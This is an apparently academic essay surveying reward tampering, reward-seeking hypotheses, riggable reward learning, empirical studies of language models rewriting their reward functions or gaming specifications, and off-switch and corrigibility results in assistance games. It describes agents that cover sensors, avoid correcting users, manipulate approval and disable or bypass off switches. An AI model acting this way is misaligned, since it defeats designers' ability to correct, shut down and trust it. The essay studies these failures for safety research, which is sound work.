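This objection is right about expected loss, so the theorem doesn't make the CR agent's approach useless. But the lower figure depends entirely on the assumption that the faults are random swaps. In ordinary Bayesian prediction, the data eventually correct a poor prior if it gives the truth some weight. The CR agent's predictions of its readings do converge, but its beliefs about which rooms are corrupt may never improve. If the faults tend to produce high readings in the worst rooms, an agent that believes in random swaps can lose 5/6 a step for as long as it runs, with nothing in its experience to suggest a problem. The two remedies in the rest of the paper don't rely on such a prior alone. One gives the agent information about rooms it is not in, and the other makes it choose partly at random.

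### The hypothesis that "good" means "rewarded"

The CR agent's designers gave it an advantage by building in the assumption that the true reward and the observed reward are different things. Abram Demski has made a related argument about systems that have to learn what counts as good from the reward itself. If the task is to clean a building, such a system might consider two hypotheses. The intended one is that a good action is one that gets the building clean, and rewards are a sign of that. The other is that a good action is whatever gets rewarded.

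Demski argues that no reward can rule out the reward-seeking hypothesis, the hypothesis that goodness is the same thing as reward. Suppose the designers catch the robot holding a cloth over its sensor and give it a reward of zero, meaning that it shouldn't tamper with the sensor. The reward-seeking hypothesis fits the zero equally well, because covering the sensor while someone was watching wasn't rewarded. A larger penalty would have the same problem, since any number the designers send is by definition a reward.

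The reward-seeking hypothesis may even fit the data better than the intended one. A system that learns to predict its rewards will do best by tracing them to their physical source, such as a sensor or a button, and modelling that source, including its faults. Suppose the intended hypothesis assumes the sensor is fairly reliable and gives a reading of 1.0 in room B a probability of 1/10. The reward-seeking hypothesis models the stuck sensor accurately, so it gives the same reading a probability of 1. Each visit to room B then multiplies the odds in favour of reward-seeking by ten. If the robot starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended hypothesis, three visits make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking.

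Adding the same model of the sensor to the intended hypothesis would let it predict the readings as well as the other hypothesis does, but no better, and only if the model includes every way in which the channel goes wrong. The problem also arises when the channel is a person. A system might learn that its user wants whatever the user ends up approving of. This hypothesis predicts approval very well, but it has no concept of manipulation, because it counts approval that the system obtained by pressure like any other approval.

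The argument is informal and shows only that reward data can't rule out the reward-seeking hypothesis. A system won't necessarily adopt that hypothesis. If two hypotheses predict the rewards equally well, the choice between them depends on the system's prior, which could favour the intended one. The two hypotheses also lead to the same actions wherever rewards match what the designers want, so the difference may not matter for a long time. But designers can't tell from high reward which hypothesis the system has learned. Demski proposes letting people give feedback on the hypotheses as well as on the results.

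Demski's argument needs a much weaker premise than the No Free Lunch theorem does. It requires only that the list of hypotheses include the reward-seeking one, not that every corruption function be possible. A list as broad as Solomonoff's will contain programs that model the physical source of the reward, and removing them would be difficult without also removing much of what makes the list useful.

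### When the feedback is accurate but can't cover everything

Some recent lower bounds sound similar but have a different cause. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. (Reward hacking means getting a high measured reward in a way the designers didn't intend.) The proofs behind this conclusion concern the resources needed to reach agreement.

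In the model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives every state in a finite set of *D* states a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real, exchange messages, and update their beliefs. They agree on an objective when, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for it. The distance ν between two agents' starting beliefs is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign.

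Nayebi shows a lower bound for agents with limited computation, which estimate each other's beliefs by drawing sample states from them. For any ν, there is a case with one objective and two agents in which they must draw a number of samples at least proportional to 1/ν before they send their first message. For example, two agents might agree about everything except one dangerous state, which one of them considers impossible and the other gives a probability of one in a million. Random sampling needs about 1.4 million draws to have a three-in-four chance of turning up that state at least once.

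The paper then chooses beliefs for which ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states, *D*, grows, so the number of samples grows as e^*D*. With 20 states, e^*D* is about 485 million. The exponential growth comes from this choice of beliefs. If all *D* states were equally likely, the number of samples needed to find a particular one would grow only in proportion to *D*.

A second bound covers agents with unlimited computation. In the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

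*MN*²[*D*ν + log(1/ε)],

where ε is how closely they have to agree. This grows in proportion to the number of states, so it can be very large without being exponential. It also has restrictive premises. Each bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states by no more than a constant factor, the agents have to reach agreement by first constructing a shared prior in a particular way, and their initial knowledge must have a specific chain-like structure.

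Nayebi draws the conclusion about reward hacking from these two bounds in the paper's discussion, reasoning that if people and machines lack the resources to check every state, some rare and harmful states will go unchecked. That is plausible, but the propositions don't support calling reward hacking "inevitable". They show that cases demanding heavy resources exist, but not how common they are. They also don't include an agent that searches for states with undeserved rewards, so Nayebi needs a further argument to show that unchecked states would be exploited. The paper's practical advice to concentrate checking on the states where mistakes would do most harm seems sound even if "inevitable" is too strong.

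The 2017 theorem differs from Nayebi's work most clearly in what it assumes about feedback. Nayebi assumes that agents with limited computation can evaluate an objective correctly in any state they examine, so the only difficulty is the number of states. Nayebi also proves that the agents will reach agreement if they can exchange enough messages, and the paper's lower bounds measure how much communication that takes. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can visit every state as often as it likes and still not know what any of them is worth. In the building with 100 rooms and one stuck sensor, an inspector who can see the floors will find the bad room in at most 100 visits. The robot, which has only the readings, can visit all 100 rooms every day for a year without finding it. If the building had ten billion rooms, the inspector would probably miss it too, but could find it with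 enough time.

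## When does an agent gain by interfering with its feedback?

The sensor in room B gave false readings before the robot arrived. Suppose instead that the sensor works everywhere, but the robot can fetch a white cloth and hold it over the lens, after which every reading is 1.0. Fetching the cloth takes five steps, which earn nothing, and the robot does no cleaning while it holds the cloth. Over *n* steps, the total observed reward is *n* − 5 if the robot uses the cloth and 0.8*n* if it works in room A. A robot that maximises observed reward therefore gains by fetching the cloth if it has more than 25 steps left, and its true reward from then on is zero.

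A model that holds the feedback channel fixed can't represent this choice properly. In an ordinary MDP, fetching the cloth is simply the best policy. The corrupt reward MDP can express the loss of true reward, but only by treating the cloth as another place where the reading is wrong. A model can show whether an agent gains by changing its channel only if the channel is a variable that the agent's actions can affect.

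### Drawing the channel as a variable

Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams in their 2019 work on reward tampering. Each diagram is a graph, without loops, that shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow from X into a decision means that the agent knows X when it decides.

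One of their diagrams describes an agent whose reward function can change. At each step *t* there is a state Sₜ, an action Aₜ and an implemented reward function Θₜ, which is the program that computes the reward as it stands at that step. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The intended reward function Θ\* stays the same throughout, and the true reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). The agent's first action can reach the next reward by two routes:

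- A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent changes the world, and the reward function scores the result.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent changes the reward function.

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can increase its observed reward only by changing the state. The designers want the agent to earn reward this way, but if it can also interfere with its feedback, an agent that maximises observed reward has no reason to prefer the method they intended.

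Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Two rules connect this definition to the diagram:

1. Influencing a quantity can be an instrumental goal only if the quantity lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.
2. If every path from the quantity to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A robot might wipe the lens of a camera that it uses only for steering, for example.

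Θ₂ lies on a path that doesn't pass through a later action, so tampering may be an instrumental goal. A missing path would prove that the agent has nothing to gain by tampering, but the agent may have nothing to gain even when the path exists. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent can't gain by changing it, even though the diagram has the same arrows. The robot with fewer than 25 steps left is in a similar position.

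The diagram also doesn't show which changes to a reward function count as tampering, because designers change the function too when they correct a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues therefore require a list of conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to eventually match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of those conditions fail.

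The example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward function gives +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. The implemented function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the function itself. The designers don't want the agent to go around the user or enter those two squares. A standard reinforcement learning agent changes the function so that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, then collects everything.

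### The code, the training data and the inputs

Tampering with the reward function means changing the program that computes the reward, or its output. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a *Super Mario* game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score. They also count as tampering an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to activate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and neglected to eat and sleep.

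Designers often find a reward function too hard to write by hand, so they train one on human judgements and keep updating it. An agent can then gain by influencing the judgements, supplying an update of its own, or avoiding a person who would correct it. Tampering with the feedback in these ways leaves the program's code unchanged, but Everitt and colleagues group it with changes to the code because in both cases the agent ends up with a different reward function.

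Tampering with the inputs leaves the reward function as the designers wrote it and feeds it false information. The robot with the cloth does this, and so does a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. This kind of tampering is harder to define, because a camera with a picture taped in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense its relationship to the world hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues compare the observation with the features that matter for the task, such as the real number of diamonds, and call it tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between the two outside the range the designers intended. A robot that only turns its head changes what the camera shows without tampering.

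Sharing a sensor with the reward function can deter an agent from tampering with the input. A robot that covers the camera it steers with will bump into walls, and if it needs to see to keep its reward high, covering the camera makes that harder. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and still see, so a separate sensor could strengthen the incentive to tamper.

A design that removes every incentive to tamper would still leave the racing boat circling in its lagoon, because the boat tampers with nothing.

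### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. When the agent considers a plan at step *k*, it predicts the states that the plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has at step *k*. The quantity it maximises changes from

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

If the agent changed its reward function tomorrow so that everything was worth +1, today's function would still score the results, and it might assign them no value. The agent can't influence Θₖ, because Θₖ is already settled when the agent acts.

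The agent's future behaviour still depends on its future reward function, and the designer has to specify whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. If it does, an agent that currently values rocks can foresee that it would collect diamonds after a correction. That future scores badly under its current reward function, so the agent avoids the user. An agent that ignores the effect plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, so it has no reason to avoid or seek the correction.

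If the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, the rewards per step, once everything is in place, are as follows.

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1, then collects all three | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for later changes | avoids the user and collects the two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

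The agent that protects its current function does worse by the designers' standard than the agent that rewrites its function. It also tampers, by the definition above, because it goes around the user. The design removes the incentive to tamper only in the version that ignores later changes, and even there the good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. If the route to the rocks didn't pass the user, the agent would have no reason to detour and would keep collecting rocks.

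The guarantee for that version also rests on two assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues say would be easy to miss without the diagrams. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function in force at the time. A guarantee for an agent that plans for later changes also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might modify the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

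An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function won't protect that function from an accident or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues accept that designers must choose between this protection and ease of correction. Current-function planning doesn't prevent input tampering either. If the current function scores camera images, it will give a high score to a future full of white images.

### Scoring the whole history

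Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the objection that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. His alternative is the observation-utility agent. The designers give it a function U that assigns a value to a whole history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

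Σ P(*h* | past, *a*) U(*h*),

where the sum covers all possible histories. No reward arrives from outside. The cloth therefore doesn't automatically pay, because U receives the whole story, including the trip to fetch the cloth, and can give it a low value however white the images are.

Such a function exists for some tasks. If a fixed rule for choosing actions would reliably do the task, U can give a high value to histories in which the agent followed that rule and zero to all others. In one grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, this means rewarding it only if it takes one step up, goes right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is useless in practice, because anyone who knew the rule could program the robot to follow it. A useful U would also give a high value to histories in which the robot cleaned the floor by a method nobody had thought of, and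 the existence proof doesn't help anyone write such a U. Defining U over histories doesn't by itself rule out tampering, since any agent's behaviour maximises some function of its history, even if the agent is a robot that covers its sensor.

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that reward could depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that has just covered its own camera may still believe that the floor is dirty, because it remembers covering the camera, so a reward computed from that belief would stay low. This works only if the designers can read the agent's beliefs correctly and those beliefs include the facts that matter for the task. An agent trained to predict its observations has no reason to represent the state of the floor unless some future observation might reveal it.

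None of this solves the problem of the stuck sensor in room B. The robot's history is the same whether the room is good or the sensor is faulty, so any function of that history gives both cases the same value. An observation-utility agent may therefore stay in the wrong room indefinitely, even if it has no incentive to tamper.

Dewey also allowed for designers who can't choose a single U. His agent can hold several candidates, with probabilities that depend on its history. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the resulting rule, under which the agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would give the candidates if that future happened. This lets the agent plan to learn, but it also gives the agent a reason to prefer some conclusions about U over others.

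### Learning a reward function while maximising it

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives conditions under which an agent that learns its values during development has a motive to choose which values it learns. Five years later, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg published the general theory in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. Their agent will have one history *h* and end up with a reward function R. A learning process is a rule that gives the probability P(R | *h*) of each reward function after each complete history.

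An agent can't influence the process if the environment settles which reward function is right and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ), fixed for each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*),

where the sum covers all environments. An agent can't rig the process if its expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. Every process that the agent can't influence is also one that it can't rig, but the reverse is not true.

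In the paper's example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives a reward of 1. Whether the child can influence or rig this process depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | What the child can do |
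|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | neither influence nor rig |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | influence but not rig |
| Mother will say "banker" and father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | influence and rig |

The odds are the same whichever parent she asks, but with separate coin tosses the parents' answers can differ. Suppose the environment alone settled the right career. In some environments, her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she asks her mother, she becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in that environment. If she asks her father, medicine must be right there by the same reasoning. Both can't be true, so the right career depends partly on which parent she asks.

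Influence without rigging can still be harmful. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is one half either way, so the agent can't rig the process. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

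Rigging can also lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking her mother reduces her reward by 1 under both reward functions. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get as a doctor. Yet judged by either reward function alone, she would do better to ask her father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if, after some systematic relabelling of its reward functions, the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than another policy by every reward function it might learn.

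They also prove a partial converse of the basic relationship. Over a large enough set of environments, any process that can't be rigged has the same expected reward function after every history as some process that can't be influenced, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. The equivalent process can be odd, though. In the example of the parents who toss separate coins, if both would say "banker", the equivalent process takes the right reward function to be one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Neither parent meant that, so the equivalence, though mathematically sound, is weak evidence that the agent is learning something sensible.

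The paper tests these ideas on a grid of twelve squares, with the father one step from the agent's start and the mother two steps away. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as correct and train the agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns not to ask. Until it asks, its rule gives the banker reward function a weight of one half, so it goes straight to the square with the money, for an expected reward of 4.9 under that rule. Its reward under the correct function is −0.1, and going straight to the doctor's square would have given 0.9. When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks its father because he is closer. Its expected reward is 5.2 under its own rule but averages 2.45 under the correct function, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asks the mother.

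The agents that avoid these failures maximise a counterfactual reward function, the one they would have learned if they had followed a fixed default policy (here, going to the mother). The paper gives the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the message itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing the message gives it no information about that reward.

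This removes the motive to steer the answer, but the designers have to choose the default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but people usually want to be able to correct mistakes. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Such an agent wouldn't gain by changing what the user wants, but it can still have a strong motive to find out what that is, and might gain by interrogating the user forcefully.

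### Does training produce an agent that pursues its reward?

All of these results describe an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses the actions that score highest. They show what such an agent would gain by tampering, but not whether training produces agents of this kind.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its feedback. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations and plans in an environment it doesn't know in advance. Cohen illustrates the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the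 designers have no trouble deciding what is good. The agent can still explain its rewards in two ways, by the number on the box or by the number that reaches it through the camera. As with Demski's reward-seeking hypothesis, no reward can refute the second explanation.

Cohen and colleagues add to Demski's point by giving a reason for the agent to act on its uncertainty. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step by doing its job and gives the camera explanation a probability of 10%. It could spend one step interfering with the camera. If the camera explanation is right, it gains an extra 0.2 on that step and every later one. If the box explanation is right, it loses 0.8 once and goes back to work. Over *n* steps, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2*n* − 0.9 × 0.8, which is positive when *n* is above 36. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore try interfering even though it thinks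 the attempt will probably fail. The calculation assumes that the agent can interfere and that a failed attempt loses little reward, so an agent that expected someone to shut it down for trying might not try.

Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion follows from a few assumptions. In a popular summary for The Decoder, they wrote that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a capable enough agent of this kind. Their paper discusses several ways to avoid this outcome, with reservations about each. One is to make the agent maximize only its next reward, which would remove the long horizon that makes the experiment worthwhile.

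Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to the picture of the agent. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from 2022, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't normally produce one. A note he added in 2023 limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. In their simplest form, these methods change the parameters *w* of a network after each action *a* in state *s* by

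*w* ← *w* + α · R · ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action, ∇ ln π is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely, and α is a small step size. The reward R appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to the action, and the network need not represent it at all.

If the robot never covers its sensor during training, the formula never reinforces covering it. The trained network might head for room A, for dirt or for high readings, and all three habits would have received the same rewards. Turner points out that we can't infer from the name "reward" which habit the network acquired.

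Cohen and Turner disagree about whether the trained system selects its actions by predicting their reward. Cohen describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then picks actions to maximise them. Turner denies that policy-gradient training reliably produces such a system. Cohen's argument could therefore be valid for the agents it describes, while Turner is right that common training methods don't reliably produce them.

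That would leave open how many real systems are planners of Cohen's kind. According to the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's 2023 note excludes algorithms that explicitly search for actions with high predicted reward. But the type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether a system plans for reward, because a simple policy-gradient method could produce a network that plans internally, whether for reward or for something else.

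In a later reply to critics, Turner keeps his main claims but considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a network couldn't start pursuing reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. This argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then reinforce thoughts about reward that are already there.

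### What experiments on language models have found

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known direct test in 2024, on models far weaker than those of 2026. They trained language models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit in unintended ways, then put them in a new environment where the models could rewrite their own reward function. No earlier training had taught them to do this, but some did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a rate below 1%, and Turner reports 8 trials out of 33,000, or about one in 4,100. Neither retraining the models not to exploit the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

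Turner takes the result as support for his view, since the models almost never changed a reward function that was open to them. The rate is far too low for a reward optimiser as he defines it. But it depends on both how often a model noticed the opportunity and how often it was disposed to take it, so a low rate doesn't show that the models were indifferent to reward. The review instead treats the spread from ordinary exploitation to tampering as a worrying capability, but notes that the artificial series of training environments may have no counterpart in normal development.

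There is much more evidence for what Turner calls specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn reward without touching the reward mechanism. For example, a model might write the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The review reports that Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found specification gaming in reasoning models, and it counts their study and the 2024 one together as a weak positive signal about two related but distinct behaviours. Turner writes that specification gaming happens often in the most advanced models, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other deployed model he had used.

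Motives are hard to infer from any of this behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from texts about AI. Or it may be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Only the last of these would fit the claim that Turner disputes.

Turner has proposed a test that could count against his view. Researchers would train a system by ordinary reinforcement learning, without telling it to maximise reward or showing it examples of doing so, and then give it clear choices between a higher reward signal and a finished task. He predicts that no such system will both choose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and try to influence the signal itself. A stricter version also requires evidence that the system wasn't only imitating stories about machines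 that seek reward. Repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI would be enough.

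## What follows when the human who gives the feedback can be mistaken?

An assistance game (the older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) gives the robot no observed reward to interfere with. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who share one payoff,

R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ),

where *s* is the state, *a*_H and *a*_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants, which the robot has to infer from her actions. Covering a sensor doesn't raise the payoff, which depends on the state of the room and on θ. The human has become the feedback channel.

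Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so designers don't have to reward either. Teaching can take some effort. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal under two different goals, seeing it can't make a robot certain which goal the human has, even if she makes no mistakes. For example, someone who fetches a broom may want one room swept or two. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger games, the human chooses actions that teach, and the robot does better by interpreting them as teaching.

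### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a robot with an off switch. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human. She knows *u* and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *u*.
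- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of *u*, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead when *u* is positive and switches it off when *u* is negative, so waiting pays max(*u*, 0). Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* and never less than 0, the same holds for the averages:

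E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the robot thinks both positive and negative values of *u* are possible.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a perfect human to decide yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot waits because her decision contains information that it lacks, not because it has an instinct to obey.

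The result holds only if the human's decision depends on *u*. If the switch went off at random, it would block good and bad actions equally often, and waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is sure of *u* has nothing to learn from the human, so if there is any chance that she will decide wrongly, it does better to decide for itself.

### How often can the human be wrong?

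Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This beats acting as long as *e* is below 1/3. A human who is wrong 40% of the time still knows something about *u*, but not enough to make up for the good actions she blocks.

The value of waiting depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. If she sometimes approves bad actions but never blocks good ones, waiting yields 8 − 4*e*, which never falls below 4. If she sometimes blocks good actions but never approves bad ones, it yields 8 − 8*e*, and waiting stops being worthwhile at *e* = 1/2. An overcautious supervisor therefore gives the robot less reason to wait than a careless one does, though designers worried about accidents would probably prefer the overcautious one.

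Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't use a constant error rate. Their "noisily rational" human lets the action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*u*/τ)),

where a larger τ means more mistakes. With τ = 10, she permits the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting yields about 5.4. With τ = 20, the figures are 62% and 27%, waiting yields about 3.9, and the robot acts without asking. Under this formula, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That is a comforting assumption, and it doesn't fit a supervisor who has misunderstood something important. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, dropped the formula and worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error and any belief about *u*. The choice depends on only five summary statistics.

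A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot stops waiting once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies to keep it deferential, because this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

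### A robot with the wrong model

In these calculations, the robot knows how often the human errs and how likely the action is to be good. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's own model contains a mistake. (An "incorrigible" system resists correction or shutdown.) In the paper's example, the human is almost perfectly reliable, and the mistake is a programmer's sign error.

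The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and can tell the robot which action to take. With probability 0.1, the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In half of those cases θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even with perfect instructions, the game is worth about −1 to her on average.

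Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. Carey tries several repairs:

- Designers can hard-code the robot to stop when told to. The human then orders the safe action and switches off any robot that takes the risky path anyway. This is worth 0.9 to her on average, but it fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch.
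- They can reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, working and faulty robots alike shut themselves down, and the human gets nothing.
- They can pay the robot, on shutdown, exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would cost it slightly, but it avoids the switch if doing so brings even a small gain.

Carey objects that the off-switch theorem assumes the robot has the correct probabilities for what the human wants. Designers most need a shutdown button when they have got something else wrong, but the theorem's guarantee depends on their having made no mistakes. This seems right as a criticism of relying on the theorem instead of a working switch, though the theorem itself still holds.

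In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) keep the robot's model correct but relax three of the game's assumptions. In each case, the robot can stop deferring to the human.

The original game lasts one round. In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, a robot that proposes the first action and is told to shut down learns that the action is bad. But it might still earn something from the second action, so it stays on and proposes it in the next round. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying.

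The original result also assumes a rational human. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they evaluate long, conditional plans, which would give the robot more reason to overrule them. Asking about one small step at a time might keep the error rate low, but the robot would have to ask very often. The third assumption is that asking does not reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it by *c*, waiting yields 8 − 12*e* − *c* in the running example. With an error rate of 10%, the robot asks only if *c* is less than 2.8.

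These failures are milder than the ones Carey describes. Freedman and Gleave's robots usually pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out a plan that the human has just rejected.

One reader of the essay argued that the human's irrationality isn't the main difficulty, because a robot can cope with any pattern of mistakes that it knows exactly. The arithmetic supports this. If the human is wrong 90% of the time and the robot knows it and is free to do the opposite of what she says, it earns 8 − 12 × 0.1 = 6.8, the same as it would by obeying someone who is wrong 10% of the time. But if the robot mistakenly reverses the orders of someone who is wrong only 10% of the time, it earns 8 − 12 × 0.9 = −2.8. The robot's success therefore still depends on the weak version of the uncorrupted-feedback assumption.

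### Does a robot that keeps learning stop deferring?

A robot waits for the human because she knows something it doesn't, which leaves open what it will do once it learns what she knows. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this "problem of fully updated deference" as an objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

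In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *u* only from the human's decision. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and act only if it is. This would yield 8 in the running example if the investigation were free and reliable. Waiting for the human yields 8 − 12*e*, which is less if she makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion. A robot that expects to learn more later also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, since it couldn't use that information while off.

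Arranging the robot's beliefs so that it learns little from human behaviour about what humans want might keep it permanently uncertain, but would also give it little reason to defer to humans. If no observation can resolve its uncertainty, the robot maximises the average over the remaining possibilities, as it would with a fixed goal.

A robot that knows exactly what its owner wants, and knows more than she does about how to achieve it, serves her better by ignoring her mistakes. Ignoring her becomes harmful when the robot has learned everything its model allows and the model is wrong. The reader who commented on Freedman and Gleave's essay makes the same point, which makes fully updated deference seem more like Carey's problem in a robot that has stopped responding to feedback than a separate problem.

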